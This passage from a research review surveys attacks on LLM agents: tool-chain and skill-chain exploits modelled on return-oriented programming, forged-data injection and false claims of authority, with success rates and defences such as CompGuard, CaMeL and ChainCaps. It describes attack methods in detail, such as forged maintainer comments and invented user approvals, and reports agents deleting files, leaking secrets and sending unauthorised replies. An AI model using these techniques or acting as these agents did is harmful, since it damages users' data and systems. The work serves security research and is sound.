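4. Their joint effect exceeds what the agent's user or operator authorised.

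Return-oriented programming passes all four. The attacker's list of addresses is data, and the processor treats it like any other return addresses. The list determines the order in which the program's own gadgets run, and the program does something its owner never allowed.

The obedience test is the hardest for an attack to pass. An attack fails it only if the agent carries out the attacker's text as a request. The agent may still read the text and take it into account, as a processor reads the addresses on the stack. "Untrusted" has to cover everything the attacker writes, including text in the user role. Developers train models to follow their users, so an attacker who is the user doesn't have to get around the boundary between instructions and data, just as someone with an account on a computer can already run programs on it.

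Without this test, the use of legitimate tools proves little. Almost every indirect prompt injection uses the agent's own tools, because an attacker who can only write an email cannot supply new ones. The injected line still has the same role as injected code. The influence and authorisation tests rule out accidents, which involve no attacker, and combinations the user would have been happy with.

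### Attacks modelled on return-oriented programming

The earliest of these attacks, *Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)* (Martin and Yeung, 2024), took both its name and its idea from return-oriented programming. Its "gadgets" are references to things a model learned in training, such as a well-known story. The attacker describes a forbidden word or command indirectly, and the model works out what the description refers to and acts on the result. A filter that searches the prompt for suspicious wording finds none, because the wording appears only after the model resolves the references. Martin and Yeung got an image generator to draw a picture that its policy forbade, and a database assistant to delete a table although its system prompt prohibited the command. They gave individual demonstrations and no success rates.

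The fragments come from inside the model, but the attacker's prompt tells the model to assemble them and carry out the result. KROP more closely resembles injected code scrambled to get past a virus scanner. Non-executable memory stops scrambled code as well as plain code, and a model with perfect separation would likewise ignore a KROP prompt on a web page. *PRISM* (Zou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) applied the comparison with return-oriented programming to models that read images, using harmless-looking pictures as gadgets, but there too the model followed the attacker's written prompt.

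Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, came somewhat closer with a method they call Chain-Oriented Prompting. They had noticed that GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, judged each request mostly by itself and less by where the series was leading. They split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. When they sent four or five steps in a row, the model refused the last one. When they put unrelated requests between the steps, the model deleted a user's files in eight of ten runs and published a private key in seven of ten. With so few runs, the true rates could plausibly be as low as 40% or as high as 90%.

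The attacker wrote all of these requests and the model obeyed them, so the experiment does not involve the boundary between instructions and data. It is evidence that a safety check on single steps can miss the purpose of the whole sequence, a weakness that real reuse attacks would also exploit.

### Tool chains that a user requests

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for harmful tool chains. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 plans a chain of two to six tool calls, then runs it in a test environment and repairs any call that fails. Another model invents a plausible conversation in which the user has already asked for every call except the last. The attacker continues this conversation with a real agent and has three turns to get it to make the final call. In one example, a series of housekeeping requests ended with the agent deleting the only remaining copy of an important document.

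Across 483 cases and eight models, the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, and the agents refused in fewer than 4% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they succeeded. The chains account for only part of this success. In 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues also tried a single request for the harmful goal with no invented history, and it succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack.

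Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker knew less. In a test on real tool servers, where the attacker could see descriptions of the tools but not the data behind them, prepared chains succeeded 35.5% of the time on 32 tasks, and improvised attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time. A system prompt that told GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits before each call cut first-turn success from 87.4% to 58.6%, but success rose to 86.7% by the third turn.

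STAC requires every call except the last to be harmless, so the last may be one that a careful agent should refuse. The attacker also speaks as the user throughout.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built on STAC and compared tool chaining with other multi-turn attacks. Its benchmark contains 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. The table gives attack success rates for three of the five attack types. In the first two, the attacker is the user and either argues for the whole harmful task or requests it as a chain of tool calls. In the third, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads.

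| Model | Whole task, from the user | Tool chain, from the user | Injected through content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.2% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 93.1% |

In the row for Claude, injection never works and chaining works nearly three times in four, which seems to fit the forecast. But the chaining attacker was the user, and Claude followed its user and ignored instructions from elsewhere, as its developers intend. The attackers also had up to 20 turns for a tool chain and only five for an injection.

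The two attacks that come from the user are a fairer comparison, although the tool chain again had more turns. Dividing a harmful task into tool calls raised the attack success rate against every model, from 27.2% to 73.3% for Claude. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced the success rate against Claude to 6.9% for whole tasks, but only to 57.9% for tool chains. Tool chains evidently make harm harder for a model to recognise. AgentLAB did not test whether someone with no authority over the agent could start such a chain without giving the agent instructions.

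### Skills written by an attacker

Agents can also pick up instructions from skills, which people share through public marketplaces. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes several skills designed to work together. One skill has the agent write a progress record, stating truthfully that part of the user's task is complete and falsely that the user has approved some further action. A later skill instructs the agent to act on the record. For instance, an agent asked to summarize some files might write the summary and then delete an original that the user wanted to keep.

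The chains produced the unwanted action in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%) across six models. They succeeded against GPT-5.4 84.3% of the time. The rate fell to 17.4% when Dong and colleagues merged the chain into a single skill, and to 3.5% when the harmful goal was written openly in one skill. When the action was recorded as unauthorised, the agent still performed it in 27.0% of attempts. The user might notice nothing, because GPT-5.4's scores on the original tasks changed by an average of only 2.6 percentage points.

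Dong and colleagues also proved a limit on how well an agent can judge such a record. Suppose that the agent decides from the record and its immediate context alone. Let FA be the probability that it allows an action that the user has forbidden, and FD the probability that it refuses an action that the user has permitted. Then

FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV

where TV is the total variation distance between what the agent sees when the user has permitted the action and what it sees when the user has forbidden it. If the two look identical, TV is 0 and the error probabilities add up to 1. An agent that always believes the record allows every forbidden action, and one that never believes it refuses every permitted action. Anything in between trades one error for the other.

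The agent can avoid this limit by returning to the user's original request. Dong and colleagues tested a prompt that told GPT-5.4 to do so before relying on any file a skill had created. Attacks still succeeded 59.1% of the time, even though nobody had adapted them to the new prompt. On tasks with no attack, the agent's work passed 56.3% of checks, down from 86.7%.

Here the attacker wrote both the skills and the false approval, and the agent followed them. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious skill needs no code, because the agent will write it from a prose description. But the agent writes the code because it obeys that description.

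### Compositional exploits in coding agents

*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with code reuse, using tools that would ordinarily be considered harmless. One example combines two tools that a software team might well install. A configuration auditor checks settings files, some of which contain passwords, and writes a report. A notifier sends a report to an outside address. The auditor has no network access and the notifier is not allowed to open password files, but an agent that runs the auditor and then the notifier can send the passwords to a stranger.

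The tools are connected only by what they leave in the agent's workspace, which includes files, the conversation and environment variables (settings that one program passes to the next). They never call each other. In longer chains, other tools reformat or collect the data along the way, so a check on pairs of tools can miss the connection.

Shah and Kathrotia assembled 560 tasks, of which 360 were exploits and 200 were ordinary work. This is how an unprotected agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, did on the exploits:

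| Type of exploit | Tasks | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Core chains, covering eight kinds of harm | 280 | 223 |
| Instructions injected through files and other content | 30 | 19 |
| Changes that do damage later, during an automated build | 30 | 8 |
| Harmful goals that a planning agent divides up for another agent | 20 | 15 |

Ordinary software checked whether each exploit had succeeded by comparing the files before and after the run and monitoring a dummy server for planted marker strings. The exploits and the 100 ordinary developer tasks used the same 32 tools, so a defence could not succeed just by banning certain tools.

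Attack success rates rose with each model generation. Gemini 3.5 Flash carried out the attack in 72.9% of 354 completed attempts, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 79.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 84.5%. (The individual results for Gemini 3.5 Flash add up to 265 successes, not the 258 used to calculate 72.9%, but the difference is too small to matter.) Shah and Kathrotia call the trend a scaling law and attribute it to better planning and recovery from errors. This is plausible, but three models from one family are too few to establish a law.

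Success depended more on the kind of harm than on the model. In six of the eight kinds, the exploits succeeded at least 94% of the time, usually because each step looked like routine maintenance. Chains that had to inject a command into another program succeeded 57.1% of the time, and many of the failures came from mistakes with quotation marks. Only two of 35 attempts to set up a hidden network connection worked.

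Injected instructions succeeded 19 times out of 30. These successes are ordinary prompt injections that happen to use several tools, and they suggest that an attacker facing Gemini 3.5 Flash would have little reason to give up injection.

### What the scanners could have found

Five scanners examined each of the 32 tools separately and flagged none. Two of them, Bandit and Semgrep, look for dangerous patterns in code. The other three were a Cisco product, a simple code checker and a review by language models. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that checking tools in isolation is fundamentally flawed.

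The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers chose tools that were harmless individually, and flagging any one of them would have been a false alarm. The test confirms that reviewing tools one at a time cannot find a danger that exists only in combinations, but this follows from the test's design. The reviewers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both language models from 2024. The study does not show how well a current model would do if it saw all 32 tools together.

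### Who wrote the work order

Most of the core chains begin with what Shah and Kathrotia call a routine work order, such as a ticket that asks the agent to check a project's configuration and post a summary. They say such an order may come from outside and a developer may paste it into the agent. This makes the chains difficult to classify.

If an attacker wrote the order, the agent is obeying the attacker's text, which pasting has moved into the user role, where the model is expected to follow it. If the developer wrote it in good faith, the agent is obeying only its user, but no attacker has influenced the chain and the leak is an accident. It is also less clear that the leak was unauthorised, since the developer may have asked for every step without foreseeing the result. A success rate that combines the two cases does not measure how often an attacker could cause the harm without giving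 orders.

There is little evidence from deployed products. A blog post by fatherlinux (2026), *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*, discusses a reported attack in which a series of individually reasonable steps led a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The blogger could not reproduce the attack in eight trials.

### Defences that follow the data

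Shah and Kathrotia also built a defence, CompGuard, that limits what each tool can do and tracks what happens to its output. It works as follows:

1. Each tool declares in advance which files, network addresses and environment variables it needs.
2. When the agent calls a tool, a supervising program grants it only those permissions and withdraws them when the tool finishes. No two tools hold permissions at the same time.
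3. The supervisor labels passwords and other secrets, and keeps the label on anything derived from them as it moves between files, variables and the conversation.
4. Before data leaves the computer, the supervisor checks that the user asked for an external report, that the data contains nothing derived from a secret, and that the tool declared the destination.
5. The Linux kernel blocks any file or network access outside the permitted set.

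In the example above, the auditor is allowed to read the passwords and the notifier is allowed to send reports, but this report carries the label, so the notifier cannot send it.

CompGuard stopped every chain that reached a forbidden action, a block rate of 100%, but it acted slightly late in two cases. One tool sent 18 bytes of a marker string to a listener on the same machine before the supervisor shut it down. Another tool changed a settings file in the workspace, which the supervisor then restored. If these cases count as successful attacks, the average success rate over the core chains is 0.8%.

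False alarms were rare. CompGuard wrongly blocked two of the 100 ordinary developer tasks, and none of the 615 tool calls in a separate set of 100 cloud-computing problems. An earlier version that labelled whole files as secret had wrongly blocked 10% of the developer tasks, because files that contain a password often contain many harmless settings too. The agent solved more of the developer tasks with CompGuard (98) than without it (91), since the restrictions kept it from straying from the task and running out of turns.

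Enforcing the rules in the kernel was important because the kernel checks what a program does, however the command is worded. Shah and Kathrotia also tried a simpler filter that inspected the text of each command. When the filter blocked a command, the model often rewrote it in a form the filter did not recognise. In the 30 tasks they could compare, attempts to inject a command succeeded 19 times with the filter and 17 times with no defence.

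These are encouraging results, but the same two people designed the exploits, the ordinary tasks and the defence. They didn't test an attacker who knew about CompGuard and adapted to it, and adaptive attacks had broken most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. CompGuard has an advantage over defences that depend on a model's judgement, because the kernel enforces its limits whatever the model writes. The labels are less certain because the supervisor recognises secrets partly by their names and by how random they look. It raised both of its false alarms over certificates that looked random enough to be passwords.

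*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the restrictions to the data itself. The paper addresses what it calls permission laundering, in which an agent passes every check on individual tools but the chain as a whole does something unsafe. Each piece of data carries a list of the places it may go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them could, so no sequence of tools can add a destination to the list. For example, if a confidential document may go to the screen or a local file, and a public template may also go into an outside email, a summary that uses both may go only to the screen or a local file.

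On 82 tasks and five models, this rule reduced attack success rates from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of harmless tasks. The rule depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, and it covers only data that visibly passes through the software enforcing it.

### Harmless skills without a malicious order

Two further studies avoid the uncertainty over who wrote the order, in different ways. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of skills. One skill could only find things, such as files or devices, and the other could act on them, for example by changing who has access. The request was neutral and never told the agent to form a harmful chain. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the object that the first skill had found.

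Harm never occurred when the agent had only the finding skill, and it occurred in 1.4% of trials when the agent had only the acting skill. With both skills, it occurred in 33.6% of trials on average across nine models. Explicitly telling the agent to use the two skills together raised the average only to 35.9%, so agents that chained the skills mostly did so unprompted.

DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, GPT-5.4 in 4.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 1.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 fits Shah and Kathrotia's view that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the two Claude results show that a capable model need not be. The neutral trials have no attacker, though, so they measure how readily an agent causes harm by accident.

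*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does include an attacker, but one who mainly chooses which skills the agent has. It begins by counting what a reviewer misses by examining skills one at a time. Suppose that two skills have two capabilities each. An agent can use one of a skill's capabilities, or both in either order, so each skill allows four arrangements and a reviewer who examines the skills separately covers eight. An agent with both skills can use one or more of the four capabilities in any order, which allows 64 arrangements, 56 of which the reviewer has never seen. Most of those will be harmless or pointless, but an attacker needs only one harmful arrangement.

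From 4,000 public skills, Zhou and colleagues selected pairs whose abilities together covered a harmful goal, such as stealing login details or installing a back door. They chose 70 pairs for each of eight goals and left the skills exactly as their developers had published them. Three security scanners passed about 98% of them. The researchers then gave the agent a request that described only a harmless task:

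| How the researchers chose the pairs | Pairs that caused the harm |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.1% |
| By similarity to the harmful goal | 7.1% |
| By complementary abilities | 17.0% |

The random pairs give a rough idea of how often such harm happens by accident, and deliberate selection made harm more than five times as likely. When Zhou and colleagues also rewrote the skills, the rate rose to 52.3%, but the agent was then following text the attacker had written.

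In this experiment the attacker also types the request, so the agent is technically obeying the attacker. But the request asks for nothing harmful, and the same words from an honest user would presumably have the same effect. A more serious gap is that the attacker can install skills as freely as a user can, and Zhou and colleagues do not show how an outsider would get both halves of a pair onto someone else's agent.

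### The third premise

None of these studies passes all four tests. The unmodified skills in *Runaway Reaction* come closest.

| Attack | Obeys no untrusted text | Only legitimate parts | Attacker has influence | Effect is unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KROP (Martin and Yeung) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chain-Oriented Prompting (Lin and colleagues) | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| STAC (Li and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
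| Tool chains in AgentLAB (Jiang and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skill chains (Dong and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agents, attacker's order (Shah and Kathrotia) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agents, developer's order (Shah and Kathrotia) | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Neutral requests (Xie and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unmodified public skills (Zhou and colleagues) | Only a harmless request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

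The third premise is only that combinations of trusted parts can do harm, and it is still correct. DeepSeek-V4 produced harmful combinations in most trials without any attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 produced none in the same trials, so how far the premise applies depends on the model.

The forecast depends on a stronger claim, that attackers can bring about a harmful combination of legitimate tools without giving instructions. The best available figure for this is 17.0%, from attackers who could choose the agent's skills, and it suggests that reuse is much less reliable against an agent than against a program. Return-oriented programming lets an attacker fix the order of the gadgets, but an agent's model chooses each tool call based on everything it has read. If the model ignores the attacker's instructions, the attacker has to influence those choices through information the model accepts as fact.

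## Attacks that falsify trusted data or context

An agent that follows only its user's instructions can still do harm if it acts on false information. Suppose a developer tells an agent to apply whatever fix a software project's maintainer has recommended. The agent has to read the project's web page to find out who wrote each comment. If an attacker can make it attribute the attacker's comment to the maintainer, the agent will install the attacker's software while doing what the developer asked. A data-only attack on a program works similarly, because the code runs as its author intended but a false value changes the result.

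### Data mistaken for trusted data

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that a single tool result can mix trustworthy and untrustworthy data. When a tool fetches an email, the email service supplies the sender's address and an identification number, but the sender writes the subject and body. An agent that trusts the service can rely on the address but not on the body, where an attacker can write anything.

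Choi and colleagues treat the model's output as a function of its instructions I, the trusted data T and the untrusted data U. The attacker adds some text A to the untrusted data. If instruction injection succeeds, the model responds almost as if that text had been among its instructions:

output(I, T, U + A) ≈ output(I + A, T, U)

If data injection succeeds, the model responds almost as if the text had been among the trusted data:

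output(I, T, U + A) ≈ output(I, T + A, U)

The attacker writes in the same place in both cases, so the left-hand sides are the same and only the model's mistake differs. Training on the instruction hierarchy, or with SecAlign, addresses the first mistake. It does not train the model to avoid the second, because the sender's address and the body of the email both arrive as tool output. A model could identify every role correctly and still confuse the address with the body.

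### Why a model misreads what a parser reads correctly

Tools usually return data in a structured format such as JSON, which uses delimiters (quotation marks, colons and braces) to show where each field begins and ends. In the simplest attack, the body of one email imitates a complete second email, with someone else's address in the sender field.

This does not work on a parser, the ordinary software that reads such formats. The tool puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside the body, and the parser always treats a mark with a backslash as plain text. Older attacks such as SQL injection therefore need delimiters that match the format exactly. A language model has no such fixed rule and infers the structure from how the text looks, so a rough imitation can still work.

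Choi and colleagues tested this on six models from late 2025 with 157 cases. They asked simple questions about a tool result, such as who wrote the first comment. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of the attacks on JSON data. For summaries of web pages, the rate was 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

The choice of delimiter made little difference on JSON. Against GPT-5.2, attacks using substitute delimiters that no parser would have accepted succeeded between 35.8% and 43.3% of the time. Completeness mattered more: across the six models, a fake record with all the expected fields succeeded at least 31.3% of the time, while loose fake fields succeeded at most 20.0% of the time.

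A filter therefore has to look for more than one or two characters. When the researchers stripped the untrusted fields of every character that had worked as a delimiter, attacks on JSON succeeded at most 3.0% of the time. But the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file names contain the same characters.

### Attacks on working products

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated data injection against agents that people already use. A browsing agent typically gives the model a summary of a web page in which each button and piece of text has a number, and the model selects what to click by number. The researchers posted a product review that imitated the entry for a harmless button but carried the number of the real purchase button. An agent that was summarising the reviews tried to load more of them and bought the product instead. The attack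 worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which numbers page elements at random, so the attacker could not predict the purchase button's number.

Two other attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, the forged maintainer's comment led the agents to run an attacker's command on the developer's computer. The other targeted agents that review proposed code changes. The attacker submitted a malicious change and put a forged record of a tool call in its description. The agent concluded from this record that it had already inspected the code and found it harmless, so it merged the change.

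Asking the user for approval gave little protection. The coding agents asked before acting, but they justified the request with the same false belief, for example that the maintainer had suggested the command. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying which button.

Choi and colleagues reported the attacks to all four vendors before submitting the paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. FPT IS, an IT company, says in its post *Agent Data Injection* that the attack has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because it is a weakness in how agents work rather than a flaw in one product.

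### Instruction injection and data injection compared

The most important experiment used AgentDojo, the test on which Nasr and colleagues had attacked Meta SecAlign. Choi and colleagues ran its 935 existing instruction injections and 108 new data injections against an agent built on GPT-5.2. They tried the agent first with no protection beyond the model's own training, then with a series of added defences. Instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts under any of these conditions, and in 0.2% with no added defence. The results for data injection were very different:

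| Added defence | What it does | Data injection succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the model to its training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has another model compare the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside content | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable suffix to the name of each field | 28.7% |
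| CaMeL without policies | Keeps outside content away from the model that chooses tools | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Applies rules to each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks data that influences a decision indirectly | 0% |

The defences near the top look for signs of an instruction or a change of task, and data injection shows neither. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one of those 14. A plan made in advance helps little if the attack supplies false values for steps already in the plan.

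*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) contrasts scanning, which checks what a text contains, with provenance tracking, which records where it came from. Provenance is more useful here because a forged sender's address looks the same as a genuine one. CaMeL can in principle stop a tool from acting on an address that came from an email's body. In its normal mode it often failed to do so, apparently because a programming error dropped the provenance label whenever a model extracted a value from a tool result. Choi and colleagues reported the error to the developers.

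The strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% when it had no added defence. It completed 81.4% with Progent and 83.3% with random field names. With random names, an attacker can't forge a particular field without guessing the suffix, but the agent still counted a fake payment when it added up a whole list.

The contrast between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates how much harder instruction injection had become. The instruction injections came from AgentDojo's existing set and had not been tuned to GPT-5.2, whereas the data injections were a new kind of attack that developers had had no chance to train against. Edelman and colleagues later got instruction injection to work on the newer GPT-5.4 in the same environment. The data-injection test also counted an attack as successful even if it only led the model to give the user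 a wrong answer. Still, the experiment shows that a model's resistance to a large collection of injected instructions can give it almost no protection against forged data.

### Contextual integrity

An attacker can also mislead an agent without forging a record, by writing an ordinary email that contains a lie. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of a travel refund request that falsely says the head of department has approved it. This claim is not an instruction, and the agent would be right to rely on it if it were true.

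They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory holds that no information is simply private or public. Whether it is right to pass something on depends on the norms of the setting, and each norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend these from disclosing information to taking any action:

| Parameter | Question for an agent | In the refund example |
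|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is really asking? | The employee who claims the refund |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The holder of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The employee and the department |
| Information type | What is the action or the data? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority would the agent act? | The head of department's approval |

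An attacker can supply a false value for any of the five parameters that would make the action appropriate if it were true. The agent also has to decide whether the action is legitimate overall, for instance whether it serves the user's interests, so an attacker can leave all five parameters accurate and argue about the action's consequences instead.

The theory is useful for sorting attacks that otherwise seem unrelated. A fake system message falsifies the sender, and a claim that the user has already agreed falsifies the transmission principle. However, an agent cannot use the theory to check whether the head of department approved the refund.

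### One changed clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails to test existing defences. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one email, it claimed that someone had already authorised the recipient's email assistant to reply; in the other, it said only that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Neither email used the usual vocabulary of prompt injection.

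Two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. This is unsurprising because the detectors received only the email, and whether a reply is authorised depends on what the user has said.

The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. Some users had asked it to reply, and others had asked only for a summary, in which case it should have sent nothing. The table compares Llama 3.3 with the SecAlign version of the same model:

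| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama 3.3 sent a reply | SecAlign sent a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign's training made unauthorised replies much more common. The false claim of authority had little effect, raising the rate by only about three or four percentage points in each model. Both models mostly treated a request for a summary as permission to write to people, and SecAlign did so more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have taught it to react to the wording of typical injections, or may have conflicted with a system prompt that allowed the assistant to act when appropriate. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

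SecAlign also became worse at reporting attacks. On 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public contest, neither model sent anything, but Llama flagged 89.8% as suspicious and SecAlign only 54.6%. Training the model to ignore injections apparently made it less likely to mention them.

### Emails tuned to the agent

Llama 3.3 was an old model by 2026, and stronger models were much harder to fool with these emails. The original emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reply in only one of 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised a reply.

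Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model, with access to the assistant's system prompt, rewrite the emails. After each attempt, a judging model described how the assistant had interpreted the claim of authority, and the attacking model revised the email. Each scenario had three independent series of up to 15 attempts. At least one attempt succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

This compares as many as 45 attempts with one, so part of the increase comes from persistence. But the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The researchers had told the attacker that the assistant was likely to accept claims that appeared in the user's own words. The attacker's most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it lower in the email thread. The assistant had treated the claim in the original email as an outsider's assertion, but it treated the invented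 message as the user's own instruction.

The best of these emails also worked on other models without changes, with success rates of 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. Nonsense strings that an optimiser has tuned to one model often fail on another. A plausible forgery may transfer better because none of the models has a way to check who wrote the quoted message.

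In another version of the test, the attacker was not allowed to invent approvals and had to rely on persuasion, such as stressing the harm a delay would cause the user. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate reached 79.0% on GPT-5.2, but the attacker sometimes invented approvals anyway, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't treat the figure as precise.

### Permission that spreads

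Agents can misjudge what they are allowed to do even when nobody is deceiving them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague of the user forwards an email from someone outside the organisation and makes two requests. The assistant is allowed to fulfil one, such as updating the status of a legal case, but not the other, such as telling an outside law firm that the user accepts a contract clause.

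The assistants nearly always carried out the permitted request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sent the unauthorised message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said beforehand that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Much of the problem therefore came from the user not stating a limit that a human assistant might have assumed.

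Past experience can also make up for the missing limit. In a separate test, a user allowed an assistant to handle one kind of request from a colleague, who then asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted the new request 29.9% of the time when it came right after the permission, but 7.0% of the time when the assistant had first handled one to ten ordinary requests. The rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

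An attacker who can alter the history could turn this against the user. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the security company Forcepoint's analysis of agents with long-term memory. Hidden text on a web page can enter such an agent's memory as a fact, which the agent trusts weeks later in an unrelated task. By then the agent may have no sign that the claim came from a stranger.

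### Two situations and one policy

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no agent can avoid every error of this kind. In the refund example, the agent might have no way to check the approval. The email and everything else it can see would then be the same whether the head of department approved the payment or an attacker made the approval up.

Whatever the agent's policy is, it can depend only on what the agent sees. Let p be the probability that it pays after reading this email. Since the two situations look the same, p is the same in both, and the two kinds of error add up to a fixed amount:

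P(pays the attacker) + P(refuses the genuine claim) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two probabilities must therefore be ½ or more. An agent that pays 30% of the time accepts 30% of such forgeries and rejects 70% of such genuine claims. This is the extreme case, with zero total variation distance, of the bound that Dong and colleagues proved for agents that read a progress record.

The proof is correct, and it is very general because it assumes nothing about how the agent works. A human clerk with the same email and no telephone would face the same choice. But the proof fixes only the sum of the two error rates, and one error may be more harmful than the other. Paying every time could be sensible for small refunds in a company where forgeries are rare, while refusing every time could be better for large transfers to new accounts.

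The proof also requires two situations that look identical to the agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that it does not show such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. If the agent can look up the approval in the department's own records, it will find an entry for the genuine claim but not for the forged one, so the theorem no longer applies to those two situations. Cryptographic proof of who sent a message would have a similar effect, as would asking the user.

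Verification would probably stop many of the attacks that succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Most of them relied on an invented message from the user, and an assistant with access to the user's sent mail could look for the original. Other claims are harder to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention an email saying that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. There may be no database that can confirm this, and an agent that consults its user about every such claim saves the user little work. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work more independently. This is plausible, but their experiments don't measure it.

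### What separation promised

Whether these attacks defeat the separation of instructions from data depends partly on the definition of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define it in *PIAtlas* as text supplied as data that the model treats as an instruction with high authority. An email that only contains false information would fall outside that definition. But OpenAI's guide for users counts as prompt injection an email whose misinformation tricks an agent into sharing bank statements. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's objection that an exploit he had written about in August was not a classic prompt injection, since the model had never followed a malicious instruction. He called it a "confused environment attack" instead.

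A more useful test is whether an attack breaks the promise of separation, which is that untrusted content may inform a model but not change its goals or permissions, as the 2026 survey of language-model vulnerabilities puts it. By that standard, the invented message from the user is a failure of separation, because text inside an email gave the assistant permission to send a reply when it had none. The forged record of a tool call is at least partly a failure too, because the model treated a stranger's text as the history of its own actions.

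The product review with the false button number broke no such promise. The agent kept its goal and its permissions, and was wrong only about what the button did. This attack passes the four tests for a true counterpart of code reuse, which none of the tool-chain attacks fully passed. The agent follows no instructions in the review and uses only its ordinary tools, yet the attacker determines what it clicks, and the user never authorised a purchase. The forged comment from the maintainer is harder to classify. The agent runs a command the attacker wrote, but only because the user told it to trust whatever the maintainer wrote.

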